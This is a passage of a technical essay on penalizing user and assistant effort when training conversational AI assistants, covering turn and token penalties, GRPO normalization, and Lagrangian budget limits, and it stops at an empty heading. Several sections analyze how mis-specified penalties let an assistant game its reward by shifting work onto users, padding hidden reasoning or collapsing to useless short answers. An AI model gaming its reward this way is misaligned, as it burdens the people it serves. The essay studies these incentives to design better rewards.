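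Counting turns also encourages the assistant to combine questions. Zhang and colleagues say their immediate bonus gives the model an incentive to seek several facts with one question, and their simulated user answers all the parts at once. A real user who gets four questions in one message switches back and forth somewhat less but still has to think of four answers. The cap on the bonus limits this incentive but doesn't remove it. A word count like REVOIR's accounts for long answers better but still misses the work of looking something up.

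I therefore think it is better to penalize effort than the number of questions, although none of these papers tests this directly by training the same assistant with each penalty. The best evidence is PPP's preliminary experiment, in which effort-based penalties raised the share of good questions from 51% to 90%. A flat penalty per question might also have raised it, since useless questions don't improve the task score. And PPP defines a good question as one that was easy for the simulated user, so the result partly reflects what the penalties were designed to encourage.

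Counting questions requires no judgment, and it captures a real burden, because any question interrupts the user, however easy it is to answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should seek clarification, cites earlier research showing that the effect of an interruption depends on when it comes. A sensible penalty might combine a small fixed amount for each interruption with the predicted time to find and write the answer. PPP's three classes are a crude version of the time-based part. Developers would do better to replace them with times from real people, especially since Sun and colleagues' study with programmers found a gap between simulated and perceived effort.

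## Who pays when only the assistant's tokens are charged?

A one-sided penalty is an efficiency term that penalizes one party's effort but not the other's. The simplest version penalizes only the assistant's tokens. One-sided penalties encourage cost shifting, in which the assistant reduces its penalty by moving work to a party or channel that isn't penalized.

Suppose a user needs instructions for moving photos off an old phone. One assistant writes a complete reply of 400 words. Another writes 150 words but leaves out a step, so the user types a 25-word message asking about it and gets a second 150-word reply. The user succeeds in moving the photos either way. At the average speeds given earlier, 238 words per minute for reading and 19 for composing, the complete reply takes about 101 seconds to read. The two shorter replies take 76 seconds to read and the follow-up message takes 79 seconds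 to type, or about 155 in total. The exchange with the second assistant therefore takes the user about 54 seconds longer, even though that assistant writes 100 fewer words.

Whether training favours the terse path depends on what goes into the cost:

| What the penalty charges for | Complete reply | Terse path | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's words only | 400 | 300 | Terse |
| All words, at the same price | 400 | 325 | Terse |
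| All words, typing at 2 times the price of reading | 200 | 175 | Terse |
| All words, typing at 4 times | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| All words, typing at 12.5 times | 32 | 49 | Complete |
| Replies from the assistant | 1 | 2 | Complete |
| User's words after the request | 0 | 25 | Complete |
| User's time in seconds | 101 | 155 | Complete |

The terse path saves 100 words of reading and adds 25 of typing, so the complete reply takes less effort only if typing a word takes more than four times as much effort as reading one. The measure that Imai and colleagues use counts both sides of the conversation but weights typing only twice as heavily as reading, so the terse path still gets the lower total even though it is slower. Counting both sides is therefore not enough if the weights are wrong.

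A penalty per turn can make up for some of the effect of penalizing the user's typing too little. Under CToM's penalty for mathematics and writing, the extra turn adds more than the terse path saves through shorter text. In coding, one turn adds as much as 125 visible tokens, and the terse path saves about 133 (at three-quarters of a word per token), so its total penalty is very slightly lower.

### Charging only for turns

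A penalty on turns ranks the two photo conversations correctly, but an assistant can avoid it by putting more into each turn. Suppose a travel assistant has four questions, and two of them, about airports and checked bags, matter only if the user wants to fly. Each question is 15 words long and needs a 10-word answer, which takes the user about 35 seconds per question. Asking all four in one message takes one turn and 142 seconds. Asking first whether the user wants to fly, and then only what still matters, takes two turns and 71 seconds if the user prefers the train. The turn penalty favours asking all four at once. That is the better choice only if the user needs to answer all four anyway.

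The same penalty encourages long replies that answer every question the user might ask next. Language models already tend to write these. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied how people and assistants reach a shared understanding in three collections of conversations. WildChat and Bing Chat contain real conversations with OpenAI models, while in MultiWOZ a person plays the assistant. A language model labelled what each message did, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of three researchers. The AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the people playing assistants. The tasks in the three collections differ, which may explain part of the gap.

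### Charging only for what the user types

If the reward penalizes only the user's tokens, the assistant does best when the user never has to reply. It can guess at whatever the user left out and write a long document based on the guess. The penalty doesn't count the effort of reading that document, or of fixing it in a word processor if the user gives up on the assistant. PPP's evaluation partly corrects for this by treating a wrong guess made without asking as high effort for the user, but its training reward does not.

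The penalty would also strengthen models' existing tendency not to ask questions. Shaikh and colleagues built a test from 1,740 real opening requests, including code snippets with no instructions. On requests where they expected a good assistant to clarify or follow up, the models took the appropriate step only 2.2% of the time. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar tendency in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

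Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well models perform when they answer before they have the whole request. They split 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. One conversation begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and the user mentions only later that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model got the original instruction in one message. When models got the same pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of the original score, so rewording the instructions explains little of the drop.

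In mathematics and coding, the timing of the first attempt at an answer went with a large difference in the final score:

| When the model first attempted an answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| First 20% of the conversation | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| Last 20% | 64.4 |

All 15 models scored higher in the last group than in the first. The way conversations ended may have widened this gap, so it doesn't show that making a model wait would double its score. A conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so if the researchers measured progress against the turns actually taken, a correct first attempt always landed in the last group. Failed conversations continued until the user had nothing left to reveal, which pushed their first attempts towards the beginning.

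A second experiment gives cleaner evidence that a bad start is hard to repair. After the gradual conversation, the user sent one more message that restated every requirement. GPT-4o's average score over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when the same requirements were given in the first message of a new conversation. GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 50.4 to 66.5, compared with 84.4 in a new conversation. When a conversation has gone wrong, a user may do better to open a new one and enter everything again. This takes considerable effort, which may not be counted against the original conversation at all.

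Early answers also gave users more to read. The models tended to keep parts of their wrong attempts, so the final answers were usually 20% to 300% longer than when the models received complete instructions. Even correct programs were 27% longer, at 850 characters instead of 668.

These results don't show that short replies are the problem. Laban and Hayashi grouped the ten conversations that each model had about each instruction by reply length, which holds task difficulty constant. Conversations with the shortest replies scored higher than those with the longest in five of the six tasks, such as 55.3 compared with 42.5 in coding. The exception was writing commands for other software, where the shortest replies scored 41.5 and the longest 50.8. A short reply can be a focused question or an incomplete answer, and a token count doesn't distinguish between them.

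### How often real users do the repairs

In Shaikh and colleagues' logs of people talking to AI assistants, 18% of the users' messages corrected a misunderstanding and another 5% repeated a request in different words. When a person played the assistant, the figures were 3% and 4%. Users also abandoned conversations and started over. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7% of sessions began by correcting or rephrasing an opening request from the previous half hour. An efficiency term computed separately for each conversation would score such a restart as two short conversations.

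Users were also more likely to correct or repeat something if they had just done so. In WildChat, the chance was 12% in the first turn and 30% immediately after another correction or repetition. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. One failed repair may lead to the next, but a difficult request could also cause several repairs in a row, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the logs.

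The assistants' failure to ask may not have caused the trouble. The AI assistants clarified in 2% of their turns, as did the people playing assistants in MultiWOZ. Users, however, clarified in 6% of their messages to AI assistants and 3% of their messages to human ones. The human assistants may have needed to ask fewer questions because their tasks were clearer.

Neither study varied a penalty on length or effort. Their results describe how models behaved with their existing training, and show how much work users can end up doing if a penalty strengthens that behavior.

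### Charging only for visible tokens

If the penalty counts only visible tokens, the assistant can reason, draft and check at any length in hidden tokens, while the provider pays for the computing and the user waits.

The trade can be a good one. At three-quarters of a word per token, reading a token takes about 0.19 seconds, while waiting for a hidden token takes 0.02 seconds if the model generates 50 tokens per second. Preventing the 25-word follow-up and second reply in the photo example would save the user 117 seconds, enough time to generate about 5,800 hidden tokens. Waiting is probably also less tiring than typing a correction.

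But because the efficiency term doesn't count hidden tokens, it doesn't discourage a third revision that improves nothing. In mathematics, CToM's limits allow up to 9,728 tokens of drafts and predictions per turn, of which the user sees at most 2,048. At the same assumed speed, the hidden part would add up to 154 seconds of waiting, which is longer than the correction it might prevent would take. Actual drafts are presumably much shorter than this, since CToM showed only about 300 tokens per turn on average.

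A penalty on visible tokens also penalizes text that makes an answer easier to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which examines AI tools for regulated firms, estimates how much of a tool's output a person must review to keep errors below a set limit. If the tool doesn't indicate its confidence, the reviewer has to check everything. If it cites its sources and states its confidence, the reviewer has to check 49%, and errors stayed within the limit on new data in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool verify its own work as well reduced the share only to 44%, took 2.3 times as long, and pushed errors above the limit.

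Citations and statements of confidence use visible tokens, while self-verification can be hidden. In this case, a penalty on visible tokens alone would discourage the faster and more reliable option and leave the slower one unpenalized. The difference between reading an answer and checking it will carry over to other tools, though the exact percentages may not.

More visible text doesn't necessarily help the reviewer. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people had to find errors made by a computer-use agent. The existing display showed a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, and participants using it missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A ten-token citation might be more useful to a reviewer than a ten-thousand-token log, so a developer who wants to reduce the work of checking can't base the penalty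 on length.

Review can also become the user's main burden as agents produce more. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes research runs whose output grew faster than its authors could review it. It also mentions another project, ScientistTwo, in which agents wrote 86 papers and people read 33. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer first has to reconstruct the author's reasoning. It offers no measurements, and the claim surely depends on the script and the reviewer. If it holds even some of the time, an estimate based on reading speed greatly understates the effort of reviewing a reply that contains such a script.

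### What happens when training adds a penalty

Zeng and colleagues report one of the few comparisons in which only the penalty changes. CToM's penalty covers both sides of the conversation but gives too little weight to the user's typing. If that underweighting shifted work to the user, the simulated user should have typed more after training with the penalty.

In conversations where the user replied at least once, adding the penalty reduced what the user typed after the opening request from 113 tokens to 87 in writing, from 78 to 69 in coding, and from 93 to 90 in mathematics. Only the reduction for the writing task is clearly larger than the noise. The assistant's visible text also became shorter in all three tasks, so neither side wrote less by making the other write more. The assistant's hidden drafts weren't penalized in either condition, so some of the work may have moved there.

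This is a mild test of whether the assistant shifts work onto the user. Zeng and colleagues instructed their simulated user to answer briefly, but a real person might have needed more words to explain a problem. The penalty per turn also discouraged the assistant from splitting its answers across turns.

Sun and colleagues found that without PPP's effort reward, the software agent learned during training to ask more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or had to research. With the reward, questions per conversation rose from 0.5 to 1.2, mostly because the agent asked more easy ones. Questions the user couldn't answer became more common at first and then declined, while those requiring research stayed rare. The agent could search the code itself, but without a penalty for user effort, training did little to encourage it to search before asking.

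PPP's result is evidence that an assistant can shift work onto the user when its reward omits the user's effort, but it doesn't show what penalizing the assistant's tokens would do. A direct test would train one assistant with a penalty on its own tokens and another with a penalty on the user's total time, then compare how long people take with each. CollabLLM, CToM and PPP don't include this comparison, so the terse-reply example remains a prediction from the incentives.

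### When a short answer is the right one

Users sometimes benefit when effort shifts to them, because many would rather have a short answer and ask for details if they want them. The photo example is biased against short answers because its user always needs the missing step.

Let $p$ be the share of users who need it. The first 150-word reply takes 38 seconds to read, and the follow-up and second reply take another 117, so the average time in seconds is $38 + 117p$. The complete reply takes everyone 101 seconds. The short answer is faster on average if

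$$p < \frac{101 - 38}{117} \approx 0.54$$

An assistant should therefore start with the short answer if fewer than about 54% of users will have to come back.

For the complete reply to save time, the follow-up must also take long enough to ask. Reading 100 words takes as long as typing eight, so a user who writes only "Where do the videos go?" finishes sooner with the terse assistant, even if every user has to ask. The same is true if the user can press a "show more" button that takes two seconds to find and press. Short answers help slow readers more and slow typists less.

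This calculation assumes that users can tell when they need more information. Someone who has never moved photos between phones may not notice that a step is missing until the transfer fails, and fixing it may take far longer than reading the extra paragraph would have. The case for a short answer is strongest when the omitted material is optional, the user knows it exists, and asking for it takes little effort.

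A penalty on the user's time accounts for all of this without a separate rule against shifting work to the user. If some users in training need the details and others don't, the assistant lowers its average penalty by giving the short answer only to those who don't. A penalty on the assistant's tokens alone gives it no reason to distinguish the two groups, except where leaving out the details lowers the task score or forces the assistant to write more later.

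### Which designs charge the joint cost?

In the spirit of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's least collaborative effort, the interaction cost for an assistant could be

$$C_{\text{joint}} = \frac{u}{19} + \frac{a}{238} + m_{\text{wait}} + m_{\text{other}} + \kappa h$$

where $u$ and $a$ are the words the user types and reads, $m_{\text{wait}}$ is the time spent waiting, and $m_{\text{other}}$ is the time spent on work outside the conversation, such as checking an answer or looking something up. All of these are in minutes. $h$ is the number of tokens the model generates, hidden or visible, and $\kappa$ converts their computing cost into minutes of the user's time.

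No published reward described above includes all five terms. CToM comes closest for the conversation itself, but it doesn't penalize hidden drafts and penalizes typing only lightly. CollabLLM may not count the user's tokens, and PPP's effort reward covers looking things up but not reading a long reply. A developer could combine CToM's counts with weights based on time and PPP's classes for difficult questions, and penalize every hidden token.

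That would still leave the time spent checking, which a transcript doesn't record and which is easy to underestimate. *The Checking Problem* found that calculations made with knowledge of which outputs are wrong understate the amount of review by a factor of about 2.7. A user simulator that has the correct answer has the same advantage over a real user, so its replies can't show how long a person would need to decide whether to trust the assistant. Developers would have to time people checking different kinds of answers and use those times to set the charge.

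## Should effort be a weighted penalty or a limit?

Developers who can measure a user's effort still have to decide how to trade it against success. CollabLLM, CToM, PPP and PIR all use a weighted penalty on effort. A developer could instead set a limit, such as three questions or two minutes of the user's time, and maximize the assistant's success within it. The two methods are closely related mathematically, but they can lead a developer to select different assistants.

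### What the published prices imply

The penalty weights imply very different exchange rates. In the table, a point is one hundredth of the full task score.

| Method | What the assistant pays for | Equivalent loss of task score |
|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM, documents | 1,000 tokens | 10 points |
| CollabLLM, mathematics and code | 1,000 tokens | 50 points |
| CToM, mathematics | 1,000 visible tokens | 0.4 points |
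| CToM, all tasks | Going from no effort to the maximum | 1 point |
| PPP | One question the user can't answer | 10 points |
| PPP | One question the user has to research | 50 points |
| The older −1 and +20 convention | One turn | 5 points |

In mathematics, CollabLLM penalizes each token 128 times as heavily as CToM does. Both use the hardest problems from the same collection, so the tasks don't explain the gap.

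At average speed, a user needs about three minutes to read 1,000 tokens. Saving those three minutes would offset a loss of up to 50 points of accuracy under CollabLLM's mathematics reward, but less than half a point under CToM's. Someone who needs the right answer would presumably read for three minutes even if accuracy rose by far less than 50 points.

PIR sets no fixed trade-off between questions and accuracy because it multiplies the reward for a correct answer instead of subtracting from it. If the judge rates every question as perfectly helpful, a correct answer earns 2 after one question and 1.75 after two under Chen and colleagues' formula. An assistant with a 70% chance of success after one question should therefore ask a second only if it raises that chance above 80%. If the chance is 35%, the second question has to raise it only above 40%, so the required improvement is smaller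 when the assistant is likely to fail.

### How GRPO can cancel the weight

These exchange rates assume that training maximizes the average reward. Standard GRPO doesn't quite do this because, as in CToM's training, dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the penalty weight. The derivation starts from the advantage, the score that determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages a conversation with reward $R_i$:

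$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all the conversations have the same task reward $T$, then $R_i = T - \lambda C_i$ and

$$A_i = \frac{-\lambda\,(C_i - \bar C)}{\lambda\,\sigma_C + \epsilon} \approx \frac{\bar C - C_i}{\sigma_C}$$

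The penalty weight $\lambda$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. For four conversations with costs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the standard deviation of the costs is 0.258, and the result is:

| Cost | Reward if all succeed, λ = 0.01 | Reward if all succeed, λ = 0.1 | Reward if all fail, λ = 0.01 | Advantage in each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.98 | −0.002 | +1.16 |
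| 0.4 | 0.996 | 0.96 | −0.004 | +0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.994 | 0.94 | −0.006 | −0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.992 | 0.92 | −0.008 | −1.16 |

These advantages, including those for the four failures, are a derivation from the formula, not a published experimental result.

The rescaling also magnifies trivial differences. Suppose CToM solves a mathematics problem four times in the same number of turns, with user messages of equal length and replies of 400, 401, 402 and 403 visible tokens. With the published settings and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the advantages still range from +0.97 to −0.97.

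The weight matters again when a group has mixed results. If two conversations succeed and two fail, a cost difference of 0.2 between the successes separates their advantages by about 0.0035 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and about 0.035 at $\lambda = 0.1$. When all four succeed, the same cost difference separates the advantages by 0.77 at either weight.

The penalty's influence therefore depends on how often the assistant succeeds. If it solves a problem 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, all four attempts in a group succeed in 41% of groups. At a 50% success rate, all four succeed in 6% of groups and all four fail in another 6%. At 20%, all four fail in 41%. A weight that has little effect when results are mixed can become the main training signal on problems the assistant has mastered or can't solve at all.

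Exact ties can't fully explain the penalty's effect in CToM, because the penalty also shortened the writing conversations, where four documents will rarely get exactly the same word-overlap score. Near-ties may be enough for the penalty to have an effect. If the scores of four documents have a standard deviation of 2 points, a cost difference of 0.3 changes the advantage by about 0.15, and small changes in the same direction can add up over many updates.

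Developers can preserve the weight's effect by not dividing by the standard deviation. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) train their agents with Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that only subtracts the group's mean. The four advantages above would then range from +0.003 to −0.003 at a weight of 0.01, and from +0.03 to −0.03 at 0.1. Dr. GRPO also doesn't divide each response's contribution by its length. Dividing by length weakens the penalty per token on long failures, which can lead to longer failed responses.

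### Gating and clipping change what happens to failures

PIR has a gated efficiency term, which applies only when the task was solved. Every wrong answer earns 0, so four failures tie and none is reinforced for being short. But a failure after five questions earns the same as a failure after none, so the assistant never learns to spare the user questions when the task is hopeless.

PPP limits rewards to between 0 and 1. If the limit applies to the whole group before GRPO compares the rewards, it has nearly the same effect as a gate. However, a failed attempt can still earn the 0.05 bonus if all its questions were easy. If the other three attempts in the group score 0, GRPO's rescaling gives that failure an advantage of +1.5, the same as if it had been the only success.

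The formula Sun and colleagues print is slightly different. It limits only the reward of the conversation being scored, and it computes the mean and standard deviation from the unlimited rewards. Suppose four failures have unlimited rewards of 0, −0.1, −0.5 and −1. Their mean is −0.4, but each counts as 0 when compared with it, so all four get the same advantage, close to +1. Taken literally, the formula would reinforce all four failures, including the one that wasted the most of the user's time. This may be a notation error that isn't in the code, but anyone who copies the method should check.

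For tasks with partial credit, a developer could multiply the penalty by the task reward, so that $R = R_{\text{task}}(1 - \lambda C)$. A program that passes no tests then gets a reward of 0, however short the conversation was. If a program passes half the tests, the penalty is half what it would be if the program passed them all.

### A limit instead of a price

In a constrained formulation, the developer sets the acceptable average cost $b$ and maximizes success within it:

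$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le b$$

The usual way to solve this is to form the Lagrangian, which combines the objective and the limit in one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda b$ is a constant, so maximizing the Lagrangian is the same as maximizing success minus a weighted penalty. The difference is that $\lambda$, now called the multiplier, changes during training. After each batch of conversations, with average cost $\hat C$, the training program updates it:

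$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - b)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how quickly the penalty weight $\lambda$ changes. If the limit is 0.5, the batch averages 0.7 and $\eta$ is 0.1, then $\lambda$ rises by 0.02. When the average is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls, and if it reaches zero, the reward depends only on success.

One can also reverse the problem and minimize cost while keeping success at or above a floor $s$. The Lagrangian is then $\mathbb{E}[C] + \mu\,(s - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}])$, and the multiplier $\mu$ rises whenever success drops below the floor:

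$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\,(s - \hat R)\big)$$

Here $\hat R$ is the batch's average task reward. Dividing the Lagrangian by $\mu$ shows that this is also a weighted penalty, with weight $1/\mu$. The reverse form suits a developer who knows how reliable the assistant must be but not how much effort users will tolerate.

### When a price can replace a limit

For every $\lambda$, the highest value of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best success possible within the limit. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that makes this highest value as low as possible. In a constrained Markov decision process (a Markov decision process with a limit on total cost), the two values meet exactly. This result is called strong duality, and its standard conditions are:

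- The objective and the limit are both averages over whole conversations.
- The developer can choose among all policies, including those that make random choices.
- At least one policy stays strictly below the limit.

This holds because the achievable pairs of average success and cost form a convex shape, one without dents. If a developer flips a coin at the start of each conversation to choose between two policies, the average success and cost are halfway between those of the two policies, and a weighted coin can give any other point on the line between them. Because the shape is convex, a straight line can touch its edge at the limit, and the slope of that line is $\lambda$.

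Conversations fit this framework even though the assistant can't see what the user wants, because the whole history can serve as the state. A limit on the share of conversations that exceed a budget fits too, since that share is an average in which each conversation counts as 1 if it exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise.

A real language model doesn't meet the second condition, because it has a fixed number of parameters and gradient updates search only part of what those parameters could express. Strong duality also doesn't guarantee that alternating updates of the model and the multiplier will converge.

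### Three assistants and one limit

Strong duality guarantees that the right price gives the right value, but not that it picks out a single policy that respects the limit. Suppose a developer can choose among three assistants, each of which costs the same amount in every conversation:

| Assistant | Success | Cost | Score at λ = 0.05 | Score at λ = 0.075 | Score at λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
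| Quick | 0.60 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.40 |
| Thorough | 0.90 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.40 |

Medium is not the best choice at any weight $\lambda$, because it beats Quick only when $\lambda$ is below 0.05 and beats Thorough only when $\lambda$ is above 0.10. The best choice is Thorough when $\lambda$ is below 0.075 and Quick when it is above.

Now suppose the average cost may not exceed 3. The best policy is to use Quick for half the conversations and Thorough for the other half, which costs 3 on average and succeeds 75% of the time. Medium also meets the limit but succeeds only 70% of the time.

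If the limit of 3 instead applies to every conversation, Thorough is never allowed and the mixture breaks the limit half the time, so Medium is the best choice. A developer who wants to protect each user from a long conversation needs a per-conversation limit, because an average lets one user's short conversation offset another's long one.

The example also shows why a multiplier can oscillate. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 with a step size of 0.01, and training finds the best assistant at every step. At first that is Thorough, whose cost is 2 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.02 each time until it reaches 0.08. Quick is then better, and its cost is 2 below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls back to 0.06. Training then alternates between Thorough and Quick. Averaged over time, this is exactly the optimal mixture, but a developer who releases the latest version gets only one of the two assistants.

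### An adaptive weight in mathematics

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an adaptive weight on single answers to mathematics problems, with no user involved. The method sets an average budget of $B$ tokens. After each batch, it raises the weight if the answers averaged more than $B$ tokens and lowers it if they averaged fewer. The table compares this method's average results on four mathematics tests with those of other methods, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

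| Training | How it controls length | Correct (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not at all | 51.1 | 5,176 |
| GRPO | No length term | 48.4 | 3,484 |
| Efficient-Reasoning | Fixed penalty weight | 47.2 | 3,277 |
| L1-Max | Reward for meeting a target length | 45.4 | 2,231 |
| ThinkPrune | Token limit tightened in stages | 49.7 | 2,819 |
| LACONIC, B = 2,000 | Adaptive penalty weight | 50.3 | 2,462 |

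LACONIC was three points more accurate than the fixed weight and used a quarter fewer tokens. On a second model it was one point more accurate and used a third fewer. However, each comparison includes only one fixed weight. Another would give a different combination of accuracy and length, and might have done as well. LACONIC's 0.6-point lead over ThinkPrune is too small to interpret without error bars.

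GRPO without a length term achieved about 60% of LACONIC's reduction in length. One likely cause is that training limited every answer to about 4,000 tokens, which discourages long answers.

An adaptive weight still has settings to choose. Liu and colleagues cap the multiplier so that a correct answer that is too long never scores below a wrong one within the budget. They found similar final rewards with step sizes of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01. But they also lowered the cap for the largest step size, so the experiment doesn't show that step size alone makes little difference.

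LACONIC also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in a group is correct and at least one exceeds the budget, the multiplier cancels out, as in the four-conversation example. Adjusting it then does little more than turn the length penalty on or off, because a multiplier of 0.01 shortens answers as strongly as one of 0.1, while a multiplier of zero has no effect. Liu and colleagues don't test this, and training without that division would avoid it.

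### Why a limit can make answers collapse

The standard Lagrangian penalizes answers above the budget and rewards those below it. Liu and colleagues found that this drove their model to extremely short, useless answers early in training, and accuracy dropped sharply. They therefore charge only for the excess:

$$c = \max\left(\frac{L - B}{B},\ 0\right)$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, answers of 200 and 1,400 tokens now cost the same. In training with the original penalty, the model eventually recovered much of its accuracy, but it ended at 47.4% with 3,281 tokens per answer. With the new penalty, it reached 48.3% with 2,119 tokens.

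How GRPO treats failures may have contributed to the collapse. Under the original penalty, if every answer to a hard problem is wrong, training reinforces the shortest one, even if it is already well under the budget. Penalizing only the length beyond the budget gives all wrong answers within the budget the same reward.

This fix changes the problem, so the strong duality result no longer guarantees the best success within the limit. Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the loss is at most $B/L_{\max}$, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest answer allowed. In their main experiment, $B$ was 2,000 and $L_{\max}$ was about 4,000, so the bound allows a loss of about 50 percentage points. They acknowledge that the bound is often loose, and here it is too loose to be useful.

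### Easy and hard tasks need different limits

An average limit lets an assistant use more tokens on hard tasks than on easy ones, which is why Liu and colleagues chose it. But the right average depends on the mix of tasks. Their model stayed close to its budget of 1,000 tokens in training but averaged 1,643 across the four tests. Answers averaged 1,049 tokens on the MATH test and 2,665 on the much harder AIME competition problems. A limit chosen for one group of users may therefore not hold for another group with harder requests.

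In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) constrain accuracy and minimize length. For each question, they seek the shortest token limit at which the model still answers correctly at least 80% of the time. They argue that a continuously changing multiplier needs carefully tuned learning rates and too many updates to be practical for language models. Their method, PALU, instead shortens a question's limit if the model reached 80% accuracy the last time it saw the question, and otherwise resets the limit to the maximum of about 16,000 tokens.

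The size of each reduction in the limit depends on how widely the lengths of correct answers vary. In the main experiment, the limit falls by the difference between the longest and median lengths. For example, if the limit and the longest correct answer are both 6,000 tokens and the median is 3,500, the limit falls by 2,500 tokens to 3,500.

After this cut, a model that had succeeded 90% of the time and didn't change would succeed only about 45% of the time, because half of its correct answers would exceed the new limit. The limit would then jump back to the maximum. The method works only if the model learns to write shorter answers before it sees the question again. Gao and colleagues warn that limits could oscillate if correct answers all had similar lengths, but in the models they examined, the longest correct answers were two to three times as long as the shortest.

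PALU reportedly made answers 65% shorter and raised accuracy by 15% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five tests. Some of the accuracy gain presumably came from the additional training rather than the limit.

PALU's rule requires repeated attempts at the same question. It could work in simulated training, where tasks recur, but a new request from a real user has no history for setting a limit. Noise is also a problem. CToM's training batches contain 36 tasks with four conversations each, so if 80% succeed, the standard error of a batch's success rate is at least three percentage points. A multiplier that enforces a floor of 80% would therefore often respond to random variation, unless it averaged over many batches or took very small steps.

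### Ten ways to enforce a budget

Lamb and colleagues' experiments are the closest to a conversation, because their agents act over many turns. Most of the experiments use AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates by writing Python code. The budget limits steps, tokens, or calls to the apps. The prompt states the total budget, and the agent sees what remains after every turn.

They trained two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on ten rewards that depend on the budget and one that doesn't. The table shows eight of the ten, with reward values calculated from the published formulas. The last column shows how far each reward fell below the best one at the same budget in the percentage of tasks solved within that budget, averaged over the budgets.

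| Reward | Success, half the budget used | Success, 1.5 times the budget used | Failure, 1.5 times the budget used | Average shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | 1 | Stopped at the budget | Stopped at the budget | 7.6 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.8 |
| Linear-Mag | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.0 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.8 |
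| Rate | 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 7.5 |
| Dual | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 2.9 |

Linear-Cost uses a penalty with a fixed weight, which reaches half a point of reward when the agent has used its whole budget. Rate and Dual learn a separate penalty weight for each budget, which rises when too many attempts exceed that budget. Dual also adds a fixed-weight penalty that grows with the size of the overrun.

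Dual's lead over the fixed weight is less than one percentage point. Most comparisons rest on a single training run per reward, and Lamb and colleagues say their few extra runs don't reliably rank the best methods. The results therefore don't show that adaptive weights are better than fixed ones, but they do suggest that a very mild penalty for overruns is a poor choice if the budget matters. Under Linear-Mag, a success at 1.5 times the budget still earns a reward of 0.75, so an agent close to finishing has good reason to go over budget.

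Rate's weakness arises when every attempt in a group exceeds the budget. They all receive the same penalty, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If they also all fail, the agent learns nothing from them. Dual's second penalty distinguishes small overruns from large ones, so training favours the attempts closest to the budget. Reinforcing the failure with the smallest overrun is useful here, and it stops once the attempts are within the budget, because all failures there earn 0.

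The comparison between Trunc and Gate is relevant to anyone who simulates conversations. Both reward only success within the budget. Trunc ends an attempt at the limit, while Gate lets it continue but gives it no reward. Gate did better by about four points, probably because the agent learns from its overruns when another attempt in the group succeeds within the budget. But Gate needs more compute, because it finishes the attempts that exceed the limit.

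Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally stayed within their budgets most often. Gate-Neg also ranks any failure within the budget above a success that exceeds it, which may explain why its agents solved fewer tasks than Gate's. This ranking makes sense if exceeding the budget is unacceptable, but in a conversation it rarely is, since a user would usually prefer a correct answer one turn late to a failure within the budget. The experiment's measure of success gives no credit for late answers, so it favours strict rewards more than many users would.

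### Choosing the number

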